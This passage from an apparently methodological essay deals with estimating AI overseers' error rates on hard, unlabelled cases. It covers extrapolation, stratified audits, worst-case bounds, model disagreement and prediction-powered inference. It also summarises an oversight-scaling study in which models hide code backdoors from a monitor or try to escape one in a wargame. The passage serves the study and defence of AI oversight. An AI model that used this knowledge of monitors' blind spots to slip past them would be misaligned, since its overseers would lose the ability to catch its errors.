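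The new sets are more awkward than the usual ones, but the researchers didn't grade them as harder, so the results can't be used to estimate how steeply accuracy falls as difficulty rises. The results also come from methods that gave the model no chance to reason before answering, and some of the sets are quite artificial. They do show that a method's accuracy can drop sharply while difficulty stays the same. An extrapolation from clean labelled items would miss such a drop even if the evaluators had chosen the right scale and curve.

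### Oversight success and the capability gap

Instead of ranking items by difficulty, evaluators can rank the systems that the overseer has to check by how capable they are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this by treating oversight as a game between a Guard, which is the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model gets one rating for its skill as a Guard and another for its skill as a Houdini. The chance that the Guard wins is

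P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is the Houdini's. This is the Elo formula from chess. It has the same shape as the Rasch model, with the opponent's skill in place of the item's difficulty. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent has odds of one to ten, or a 9% chance of winning.

The researchers then related these ratings to general capability, which they measured with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models' answers is better. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once the model plays about as well as anyone can. For each game, they used a statistical criterion to decide which flat parts the data supported.

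They used four games:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers, who are the Guards, try to identify a secret opponent through discussion and votes.
- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and the Guard judges the debate.
- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini hides a malicious change in a working program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames.** An AI system at a fictional company tries to escape from a monitor, and a third model narrates the events and decides whether it succeeded.

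In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but not better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the Houdini more than the Guard.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. They allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% success rate each have only a 51% chance of all succeeding. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate, where a judge who picks winners at random would score 50%.

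These figures are themselves extrapolations. The models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377 points, a spread of 274, so any chain that covers 400 points includes a model outside the tested range. The estimates assume that the lines continue without levelling off. Oversight would succeed more often than predicted if the Houdinis' skill at a game levelled off soon after the last tested model, and less often if the Guards' skill did.

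The win rates also combine different reasons for winning. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini loses if it can't produce a working backdoor in five attempts, whether or not the Guard would have caught one. More capable Houdinis won more often because they produced more working backdoors, but each working backdoor was no more likely to escape detection. The drop in the Guards' success therefore reflects a higher base rate of working backdoors, not a higher false acceptance rate.

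The games also need known outcomes. A program assigns the roles in Mafia, the debate questions come with answers, and running the altered code shows whether a backdoor works. The opponent's capability varies, but the debate questions stay the same. The curves therefore estimate how well an overseer copes with stronger opponents only on questions whose answers can be checked. On questions that nobody can settle, even recording who won would require another judge. Wargames illustrates the problem, since the narrating model determines the outcome and nobody checked those outcomes against an independent answer.

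### Hiding the hardest labelled level

Evaluators can best defend an extrapolation by testing it. They set aside the hardest level for which they have answers, fit their curve to the easier levels, and predict the overseer's error rate on the level they set aside. Then they compare the prediction with the actual error rate. They have to choose the scale, the type of curve and the margin of error beforehand, or they can keep trying curves until one works.

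In the example, the evaluators would hide level 4 and use the error rates from levels 1 to 3, which are 2%, 4% and 8%. The straight line predicts 10.7% for level 4, the capped logistic 14.4% and the uncapped one 15.2%. A cautious baseline, which assumes the error rate stays at its level 3 value, gives 8%. The actual rate is 15%, so both logistic predictions are close.

The hidden level needs enough items to test the straight line's prediction. With 200 items, a measured rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the prediction falls just inside that margin. With 1,000 items, the margin shrinks to about 2 points, and the evaluators can confidently reject the line.

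Passing this test is evidence that the difficulty scale orders items in a way that matters for this overseer, and that the curve can predict an error rate it wasn't fitted to. But a scale only weakly related to the overseer's errors, like the expert ratings that gave 7%, 7%, 7% and 8%, could also pass, because it is easy to predict that a flat curve will stay flat. The evaluators should therefore also check that their prediction beats the baseline. If an organisation's new cases are only slightly harder than its labelled ones, passing may be enough reason to use the curve for planning.

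To test a difficulty curve, evaluators need to hold out items at the hard end. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes between predicting a model's results on held-out items from tasks the model has already attempted (interpolation) and on items from unfamiliar tasks (extrapolation). Extrapolation is the stricter test, but an unfamiliar task may be no harder than the familiar ones.

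Passing the test doesn't validate extrapolation beyond the labelled levels. Both logistic curves in the example passed, but their predictions for level 7 are 41% and 61%. The test checked a prediction one level ahead, while the frontier items are three levels beyond the last labelled one. To check a prediction three levels ahead, the evaluators would have to hide levels 2 to 4, which would leave only one error rate for fitting a curve. More labelled levels would allow tests further ahead, but the frontier items would still be harder than any labelled ones.

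The overseer's behaviour may also change at some point beyond the labelled range. A reviewer who slows down a little with each level of difficulty may cope until a proof relies on a theory they have never studied, and then have no basis for a verdict. Engels and colleagues built such bends into their curves, but data from one side of a bend can't show where it is. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training an AI system on a substitute task similarly requires assuming that performance on the substitute stays closely tied to performance on the real task after deployment.

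Like levels 1 to 3, the hidden level contains only checkable items. If the overseer does worse on items nobody can check than on checkable items with the same difficulty rating, testing on the hidden level won't reveal the gap, and the curve will predict too low an error rate even if its shape is right.

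## Whether difficulty-stratified audits correct the estimate

An organisation that has answers for some of its hardest cases can measure the overseer's error rate at each level of difficulty instead of extrapolating from easier cases. It can then average these rates, weighting each by how often the overseer handles cases of that difficulty in real use. Pollsters do much the same when they give young respondents extra weight because a sample has too few of them. This works well when a test simply has the wrong mix of easy and hard items, but it doesn't help if the hard items with known answers are easier to judge than the hard cases without them.

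### The stratified estimate

A *difficulty stratum* is a group of items that some measure rates as similarly hard. The audit has five steps:

1. The evaluators choose a measure of difficulty that they can apply without knowing the correct verdict, since the real cases have no answer key.
2. They set the boundaries between strata before looking at the overseer's results, then sort both the test items and a sample of real cases.
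3. In each stratum *s*, they measure the overseer's error rate *e*ₛ on the test items.
4. They count the share *w*ₛ of real cases that fall in each stratum.
5. They add up the error rates, weighted by those shares: estimated error = Σ *w*ₛ · *e*ₛ.

Here is the calculation for a test made up mostly of easy items:

| Stratum | Error rate | Share of test | Share of real cases | Test share × error | Real share × error |
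|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 8% | 25% | 40% | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| Hard | 25% | 5% | 30% | 1.25 | 7.50 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 4.65% | 11.3% |

The pooled test result is an error rate of 4.65%, but the reweighted estimate is 11.3%.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the test has 2,000 items, only 100 of them are hard, and those 100 determine most of the reweighted result. The 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points for the pooled figure and 2.7 for the reweighted one. Evaluators who can label any item can make the estimate more precise by choosing which items to label. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, grouped images by how well they expected a model to do on them. In some cases, their accuracy estimates were ten times as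 efficient as those from simple random sampling. But the gain is only in precision, and it depends on being able to label whatever the sampling picks.

To estimate the overall false acceptance rate, evaluators should weight each stratum by its share of the wrong outputs, because the rate covers only those outputs. Suppose 1,000 real cases fall into three strata of 300, 400 and 300, where 5%, 20% and 40% of the outputs are wrong and the overseer accepts 10%, 20% and 40% of the wrong ones. The overseer then receives 15, 80 and 120 wrong outputs and accepts about 66 of the 215, or 30%. Weighting the strata by their shares of all cases would give only 23%.

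Nobody knows how many of the real outputs in each stratum are wrong, and the test can't measure this if its designer chose the mix of correct and incorrect answers. Zhou and colleagues, for example, gave their verifiers four of each per problem where possible.

### Positivity and missing at random

The 11.3% is correct, apart from sampling error, if two conditions hold. One is *positivity*, which requires every stratum that contains real cases to also contain items that somebody can label. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, state a strict version, in which the chance of getting a label is at least some fixed number above zero for every kind of case. They study problems such as predicting loan defaults, where a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan and the applicant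 accepts it.

The other condition is that, within each stratum, the overseer errs equally often on labelled and unlabelled items. This holds if the labels are *missing at random*, which means that within a stratum, whether an item has a label is independent of whether the overseer got it wrong. Despite the name, hard items can lack labels far more often than easy ones, as long as the strata fully account for the difference.

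If nobody can label any of the hard items, positivity fails. The easy and medium strata contribute 3.8 points to the total error rate, and the hard stratum's contribution is unknown. Evaluators might drop the hard stratum and rescale the other two weights to sum to 100%, which gives 5.4%. Or they might merge it with the medium stratum and apply the 8% rate to both, which gives 6.2%. Neither figure contains any information about the hard stratum, which makes up 30% of the cases, though both look like complete estimates.

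The second condition can fail even when every stratum has labels. Suppose evaluators can label only a tenth of the hard cases, and the overseer errs on 25% of those but on 45% of the rest. Its error rate in the hard stratum is then 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 45% = 43%, and its overall error rate is

0.6% + 3.2% + 0.3 × 43% = 16.7%.

The audit still gives 11.3%, because all its hard test items come from the tenth that evaluators can label. Labelling more items from that tenth would make the 25% estimate more precise but no closer to 43%.

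I think this kind of failure is likely, because the filters that make a whole test easier also operate within each stratum. When two proofs have the same difficulty rating, the one that experts can agree on is more likely to get a label. Labelled and unlabelled items can also differ most in the hardest stratum. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of correct answers verifiers accepted varied more between problems when the problems were hard.

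In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) argues that missing-at-random assumptions rarely have a credible basis and that researchers rarely question them. He criticises medical studies that fill in missing data with predictions from the data they have. Reweighting does something similar when it applies the error rate from the labelled tenth to the other nine tenths.

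### Worst-case bounds

Evaluators who would rather not assume anything about the unlabelled cases can calculate the lowest and highest error rates that their data allow. Manski developed this approach for many problems in economics. In the example, the overseer could be right on all the unlabelled hard cases or wrong on all of them:

lowest: 0.6% + 3.2% + 0.3 × (0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 0%) = 4.55%

highest: 0.6% + 3.2% + 0.3 × (0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 100%) = 31.55%.

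The true error rate is therefore between about 4.6% and 31.6%, if we ignore sampling error in the measured rates. The gap between the bounds is 27 points because 27% of the real cases are hard ones that nobody can label. Narrowing the gap requires labelling some of those cases or making an assumption about them.

Statisticians call a quantity *partially identified* when the data are compatible with more than one value. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing data, but abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful. The same complaint is fair here, because the pooled figure of 4.65% is just inside the bounds. Without further assumptions, the evaluators can't even conclude that the test was too optimistic.

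But assumptions can narrow the bounds, and some are easier to defend than others. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, argues that no single assumption solves the missing-data problem in general, and that what researchers can learn depends on which assumptions are credible in their setting. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied this approach early in the pandemic, when most people had not been tested. They combined test results with assumptions about test accuracy and about infection among untested people, and concluded that the true infection rate might be substantially higher than the reported one.

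Evaluators might assume that an overseer does no better on the unlabelled hard cases than on the labelled ones. This raises the lower bound on its error rate from 4.6% to 11.3%, which is the reweighted estimate. They might also assume that it does no worse than a coin toss, which reduces the upper bound to 18.1%. The second assumption is riskier, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators did poorly in one setup.

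### Sensitivity analysis

*Sensitivity analysis* is a middle course between assuming that labelled and unlabelled cases are alike and assuming nothing about them. The evaluators let the two groups differ by some amount and see how the result changes. If the overseer's error rate on the unlabelled hard cases is *d* percentage points higher than on the labelled ones, the total is

11.3% + 0.27 × *d*.

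When *d* is 10 points the total is 14%, and when it is 20 the total is 16.7%.

The evaluators can also work backwards from the highest overall error rate the organisation can tolerate. If that limit is 15%, the total reaches it when *d* is about 14, which means an error rate of 39% on the unlabelled hard cases. Reviewers who know the work can then discuss whether 39% is plausible, which is a more specific question than whether the labels are missing at random.

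Rambachan and colleagues call this kind of threshold a "breakdown" level. They used it to study a credit score at an Australian bank. When they ignored possible differences between applicants with known and unknown outcomes, the score looked more accurate for people on higher incomes. They then calculated how large those differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear.

A plausible range for *d* has to come from outside the labelled data. Evaluators could get a hint by checking whether the overseer errs more often on hard items that took experts a week to settle than on those that took an hour. But they would still have to extrapolate to items that experts never settled.

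### Hard items that look easy

The example so far assumes that the evaluators put every item in the right stratum. The estimate is still correct if they misplace some items, as long as the items that look easy include the same proportion of hard ones in the test as in real use. But a test with few hard items also has few hard items that look easy, so it may not meet this condition.

For instance, suppose the evaluators rely on the overseer to rate difficulty, and it misses the difficulty of 40% of the hard items and rates them as easy:

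| Items the overseer rates as easy | Test | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all items | 72% | 42% |
| Share of these that are in fact hard | 3% | 29% |
| Overseer's error rate on them | 2.6% | 8.6% |

The audit applies the test's 2.6% error rate to 42% of the real cases and estimates an overall error rate of 8.8%, when the true rate is 11.3%. This assumes that every hard item has a label and that the overseer errs on 25% of hard items, whether or not it recognises them as hard. An overseer that misses the bad step in a proof may well rate the proof as easy and then accept it, so the audit could underestimate the error rate by more than this.

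If difficulty ratings are unrelated to the overseer's errors, they are as falsely reassuring in a stratified audit as they are in extrapolation. Every stratum would have the same 4.65% error rate, so reweighting would not change the pooled figure, and evaluators might take the match as confirmation that the test was representative.

Having someone else rate the items' difficulty avoids relying on the overseer, but measures of difficulty often conflict. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 406 questions on Indian financial regulation that annotators labelled easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models tested. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* found that AI judges had relatively more difficulty than people in assessing whether a summary's claims matched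 the source, but relatively less in assessing whether the summary was coherent. Human difficulty ratings could therefore put a fact-checking case in the easy stratum even though an AI overseer is likely to get it wrong.

Evaluators also can't define the hard stratum as the items that overseers get wrong, because that is circular. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one hard set this way, from 245 items that at least one of their seven AI judges had misjudged. To avoid this circularity, they built a second set of 139 items by having a model make the candidate answers harder, without using the judges' errors.

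### Disagreement between models as a measure of difficulty

Evaluators can also sort cases by whether models disagree, which they can check without an answer key. They run several models on every case, then put the cases where the models agree in the easy stratum and the rest in the hard one.

In March 2026, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested how well a second model's reaction to an answer predicts whether the answer is wrong. The second model reads the answer and assigns a probability to each of its *T* tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The score is

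exp(−(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t*. A high score means that the second model found the answer surprising. The table gives the average chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It also gives the same figure for the first model's own uncertainty.

| Questions | Second model's surprise | First model's uncertainty |
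|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, with a source text) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (without the text) | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The second model's surprise was a fairly good signal on MMLU and a weak one on GSM8K. On TriviaQA with a source text, it did worse than guessing for some pairs of models, scoring 0.42 when Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the signal fails when the second model has the same knowledge gaps as the first. They point out that Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B were about equally accurate, but another pair scored 0.47 despite a 13-point difference in accuracy, so similar accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

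A simpler method did much better on GSM8K. When the second model wrote its own answer and the researchers checked whether the two answers matched, the figure rose to 0.90. But the second model was often far better at mathematics than the first, and one of the second models solved 90% of the problems. Checking answers against such a model is almost like checking them against an answer key, which evaluators don't have for frontier items. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the study predicted wrong answers rather than wrong verdicts by an overseer.

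Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that disagreement with other models best separated wrong answers from right ones when a model gave much the same answer every time. The separation weakened as the model's own answers varied more. Disagreement therefore seems most useful for catching confident mistakes that other models don't share.

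Mistakes that they do share end up in the easy stratum. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used the majority view of 100 people as the key. The published figures imply these results for 1,000 items:

| | Items | Majority verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agree | 319 | 29 (9%) |
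| Judges disagree | 681 | 251 (37%) |

Disagreement clearly did help to sort the items. But if the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong. (Some of the 29 may be differences of opinion, because the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree.)

Unanimous verdicts were more reliable on an easier task. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) used eleven AI judges to decide whether answers about images matched a reference answer. Human annotators confirmed the majority verdict 99.1% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 94.8% of the time when they split. Unanimous verdicts were thus wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 9% in Kohli's study. Evaluators can't assume that an error rate measured for unanimous verdicts on a task with known answers applies to their own task.

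Stronger judges may be less useful for sorting. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that each err on 8% of items are both wrong on about 4.8%, so about three in five of each judge's mistakes produce no disagreement. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the errors of weaker models, barely changed the correlations among leading models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, and that harder questions explain little of this trend.

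Hossain and colleagues found that a strong and a weak judge shared fewer errors than two judges of similar ability did. A mixed panel might therefore expose more of the strong judges' mistakes, though some of the extra disagreement would come from the weak judges' own errors.

Disagreement between models can also reveal errors that a majority vote can't correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority verdict of 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, and models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those the majority got wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement as weak evidence that an output is correct and disagreement as strong evidence that it needs checking. Its researchers found their first silently wrong translation because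 a second model, which they were trying out as a way to save money, disagreed with the first.

Aggarwal and Hu's study of coding benchmarks provides enough figures to try a stratified audit based on disagreement. On their 206 labelled tasks, the average judge was wrong 9.7% of the time. The two judges agreed on 188 tasks and were both wrong on 11 of them, or 5.9%. On the other 18, exactly one judge was wrong, so the average error rate was 50%. On all of SWE-bench Verified, they disagreed on 17.4% of the tasks, which gives

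0.826 × 5.9% + 0.174 × 50% ≈ 13.5%.

Reweighting raises the estimated error rate by about 4 points. The 5.9% figure is the weak part of the calculation, because the labelled tasks were unusually clear and more than half of them were faulty. If the judges make the same mistakes more often on less clear tasks, the true error rate is higher than 13.5%, and measuring how often they agree won't reveal it.

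### Two overseers with the same test score

Stratification is still useful when the reweighted total is uncertain, because a single average can hide large differences between overseers. Suppose a second overseer has error rates of 4%, 5% and 12% on the easy, medium and hard items in the original example. Its pooled error rate is 4.65%, the same as the first overseer's, but its estimated error rate on the real mix of cases is 6.8%, compared with 11.3% for the first. The first overseer is better on easy items, but its error rate rises much faster as items get harder.

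A similar breakdown by type of mistake can be just as informative. On the 245 hard items that Li and colleagues selected based on the judges' errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5%. But when the worse answer left out an important qualification, Haiku scored about 11 points higher than Sonnet. An organisation worried mainly about omissions could choose the wrong judge if it looked only at overall accuracy.

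Stratifying an audit by difficulty can also show where a better overseer would help. Zhou and colleagues found that better problem solvers were also better at verifying answers to problems of medium difficulty. This advantage largely disappeared on easy problems, and on the hardest ones it appeared only above a certain level of ability. An organisation whose real cases are mostly easy might therefore gain very little from a stronger verifier, even one that scores higher on average on a test of medium problems.

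Finally, a stratified audit can show how much of the real caseload the test never covered, if evaluators publish counts as well as error rates. For each stratum, they should list its share of real cases, the number of items they labelled, and the number they tried but failed to label. Readers can then calculate the worst-case bounds and see where the organisation most needs more labels.

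## Establishing answers for a random sample of hard items

People who build known-answer tests establish the answers first, then choose items from the ones they could answer. Evaluators can avoid this selection by first drawing cases at random from everything the overseer has judged, then finding out which verdicts were right. A proof that takes a month to settle is then as likely to be sampled as one that takes a minute. If nobody can settle a sampled proof, the evaluators report it as unsettled.

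The sample has to include outputs the overseer rejected, or evaluators can't calculate a false acceptance rate from it. Evaluators who care most about hard cases can draw more of them, as long as they record the sampling rate. If they draw one in 10 of the hard cases and one in 100 of the others, each hard case in the sample represents 10 cases and each of the others represents 100.

Evaluators can easily reintroduce selection bias by accident, for example by swapping a hopelessly long proof from the sample for a shorter one. The experts should also settle each case without seeing the overseer's verdict, or they may be swayed by it.

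### Correcting cheap verdicts with costly ones

Expert time limits how many cases the evaluators can settle, but they can often get a quick verdict on every case, for example from a second AI model. In *two-phase sampling*, the evaluators collect quick verdicts on a large random sample, have experts settle a random subset of it, and use that subset to measure the error in the quick verdicts.

Suppose an overseer has judged 2,200 hard cases. A second model checks every verdict, and experts settle a random 200 of the cases:

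| | Second model reports an error | Second model reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer was wrong | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Overseer was right | 8 | 102 | 110 |
| Total | 58 | 142 | 200 |

On these 200 cases the second model put the overseer's error rate at 29%, when it was really 45%. On the other 2,000 cases it reported 600 errors, or 30%. Adding the 16 points by which it fell short gives an estimate of 46%. In general, let *Y* be 1 if the overseer was wrong on a case and 0 if not, and let *f* be the cheap guess at *Y*. With *n* settled cases and *N* others,

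estimated error rate = (average of *f* over the *N* cases) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the *n* cases).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this idea to medians, regressions and other statistics, with the cheap guesses coming from any machine-learning system. They note that for a simple average, the formula is one that survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator. The 95% margin of error is

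1.96 × √(σ²(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + σ²(*f*)/*N*),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The cheap guesses can be badly biased without biasing the result, because the settled cases reveal the bias. Poor guesses only make the estimate less precise.

In the example, the guesses barely reduce the margin, from 6.9 points with the 200 settled cases alone to 6.7. *PPI++* (2023) improves on this by choosing how much weight to give the guesses, and finds that doing so is essentially never worse than ignoring them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same weighting to the human evaluation of AI outputs. The best weight in the example is about 0.53, which reduces the margin to 6.0 points. Reaching that margin without the guesses would take about 270 settled cases.

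A better second model would help much more. If it had been wrong about only 10 of the 200 cases, the margin would be just under 4 points. But a model that good at judging hard cases would probably already be the overseer. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for how many settled cases a study needs, which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the guesses carry no information. On the hardest cases, evaluators should therefore plan to settle close to the ordinary number.

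*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the guesses must also be independent of the settled cases. Evaluators who tune the second model's instructions on the 200 cases and then measure its bias on the same cases will underestimate that bias.

None of this makes up for settling only the easy part of the sample, because the second model may be off by much more on cases experts can't settle.

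### How many items to settle

A hundred settled items are enough to reveal a high error rate. If the overseer is wrong on 45 of them, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 10 points, so its error rate on hard cases is probably between 35% and 55%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Far fewer items are needed to check only whether a test score carries over to hard cases. If it does, the reviewer who scored 96% should be wrong on about 4% of them. If that reviewer got four of ten random frontier items wrong, the chance of a result at least that bad with a 4% error rate would be less than one in 2,000.

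Showing that an overseer is very reliable takes many more items. An overseer with a true error rate of 1% would still make no mistakes on 100 items about 37% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, evaluators need 299 items with no errors, since 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. If the overseer makes one error, they need 473. To conclude that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 items with no errors.

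These numbers apply to the overall error rate. Only the wrong outputs count towards the false acceptance rate, so if 40 of 100 settled outputs are wrong and the overseer accepted 18 of them, the estimate is 45%, plus or minus 15 percentage points.

If an expert needs a 40-hour week to settle each item, 100 items will take about two working years and 300 will take more than six. Quicker verdicts would allow a larger sample, but 400 items with a key that is wrong 10% of the time can give a worse estimate of the error rate than 100 items with a correct key. The larger sample reduces the sampling margin from 10 points to 5, while the faulty key can shift the measured error rate by up to 10 points in either direction, and adding more items will not reduce that shift.

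### Items that stay unsettled

Suppose the experts settle 80 of 100 drawn items and find that the overseer was wrong on 36 of them. A known-answer test built from those 80 would give an error rate of 45%. In the full sample, the overseer's error rate could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. Each unsettled item widens this range by one percentage point, as in the worst-case bounds for a stratified audit. Allowing for sampling error, the plausible range for all hard cases is about 27% to 66%.

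That range is wide but still useful, since even its lower end is far above the reviewer's 4%. Unsettled items weaken claims of high reliability much more. An evaluator who wants to show an error rate below 1% without making assumptions has to count every unsettled item as an error, so one unsettled item among 299 is enough to leave the claim unproven.

The evaluators can narrow the range by applying the same method again. They pick five of the 20 unsettled items at random and spend ten times as much on each. If they settle all five and find four errors, they can estimate that the overseer was wrong on about 16 of the 20 and about 52 of the original 100. Five items give only a rough estimate, but choosing them at random keeps the evaluators from pursuing only the unsettled items that look most promising.

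### Expert review, outcomes and finished research

How many items stay unsettled, and which ones, depends on where the costly answers come from.

Long expert review covers the widest range of work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the second round of First Proof, in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 AI-written submissions on ten research problems. Two or three referees read each submission without knowing who had written it. They could ask for revisions instead of passing or failing a proof, which helps when an argument has a small gap. But the verdicts are partly subjective, and the organisers have to repeat the work for each new system. Review can't settle items that experts can't follow or can't agree on. Reviewers can also reach the wrong verdict, and when the overseer is itself an expert, they may well share its blind spots.

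Waiting for outcomes avoids dependence on anyone's judgement. However, people usually act only on the outputs that an overseer accepts, so rejected outputs may never have an outcome. Accepted outputs can also contain errors that take years to cause visible harm, and evaluators who count "no failure so far" as correct will underestimate the false acceptance rate. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Most of them accepted it until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physicists could safely wait for that correction, but if the output is an assessment that a dangerous AI system is safe, the outcome that corrects it could be a catastrophe.

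Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research that people finished after an AI model's training data ends. The model can't have seen the results, but the evaluators know them. More of this research is available for testing models with earlier cutoffs. The problems come from real research, so they can be just as messy. But they are also known-answer items, drawn only from projects that somebody managed to complete. Evaluators could avoid most of this selection effect by drawing a random sample of unfinished projects now, recording the overseer's verdicts on them, and checking back in a few years. Any project that stalls would then count as unsettled. The drawback is that the result would describe an overseer from several years earlier.

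### Formal proof and FrontierMath Erdős

In mathematics, a computer can settle some questions that no person has answered. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. An AI system solves one by proving or disproving it in Lean. A separate program accepts the proof only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's own checks from scratch. The answer doesn't have to match what anyone expected. Erdős and two co-authors suspected one of the conjectures was true, and an AI-written proof showed it was false.

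Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved five in total, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts. For two of those five, only one of its three attempts succeeded, so whether an item stays unsettled depends partly on budget and chance.

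Bloom picked the conjectures by hand from 652 open problems on a website he runs, looking for the most interesting and difficult. That selection suits a test of what AI can do, but the 3% success rate isn't an estimate for all 652. The benchmark also doesn't test an overseer, so evaluators who wanted to do that would draw AI-written proofs at random, record the overseer's verdicts, and then try to formalise each proof.

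The evaluators would find it much easier to show that a proof is correct this way than to show that it is wrong. A failed attempt at formalisation may mean that the proof is wrong, or that it relies on standard results that aren't yet in Lean's library. Disproving the theorem would show that the proof is wrong, but that is impossible when a wrong proof has a true conclusion. So the unsettled items are likely to include most of the wrong proofs, which the evaluators need to measure a false acceptance rate. They would have to find the flaws in those proofs by reading them.

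Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an open-source collection maintained by Google DeepMind. An automated system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them against the original problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection, reports that contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements, in a collection that now has 7,559. It sorts the causes into three levels:

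- **Translation.** The original wording is clear, but the formal version gets it wrong.
- **Underspecified.** The original wording leaves out a condition that experts take for granted.
- **Source.** The original wording is not what its author meant.

Erdős Problem 978 was originally the question of whether a certain polynomial takes infinitely many values of a particular kind. Attempts to formalise it showed that it needed several extra conditions, and the maintainers of its informal version rewrote it.

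The 291 fixes cover only the errors that somebody noticed. Contributors find some errors by running automated provers on the whole collection and inspecting the results, which mostly turn out to be faulty statements rather than new mathematics. This works well for mistakes that make a conjecture easy to prove or disprove, but a faulty statement that is as hard to settle as the original could go unnoticed for years.

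With a formal proof, evaluators can review the statement being proved instead of the whole argument. This saves a lot of work when the statement takes a few lines and the proof takes fifty pages, but evaluators should still count an item as unsettled if they doubt that its formal statement matches the original question.

### Sandwiching

*Sandwiching* avoids the need for answers to questions that are too hard for experts. Researchers give overseers questions that experts can answer but the overseers can't. The AI model's ability lies between the two groups, hence the name. The non-experts supervise the model with the method being tested, and the experts supply the answer key. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to people who ask an AI system to build software they couldn't build themselves. It measures a method by how close the method brings non-expert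 supervision to the expert standard.

Testing non-expert overseers on expert questions is the first of two substitutes that Bowkis and colleagues propose for tasks that nobody can score. The other is finished research. The first substitute tests how overseers behave when the material is beyond them, which ordinary known-answer items often miss. Its weakness is that it assumes a non-expert facing expert questions resembles an expert facing frontier questions.

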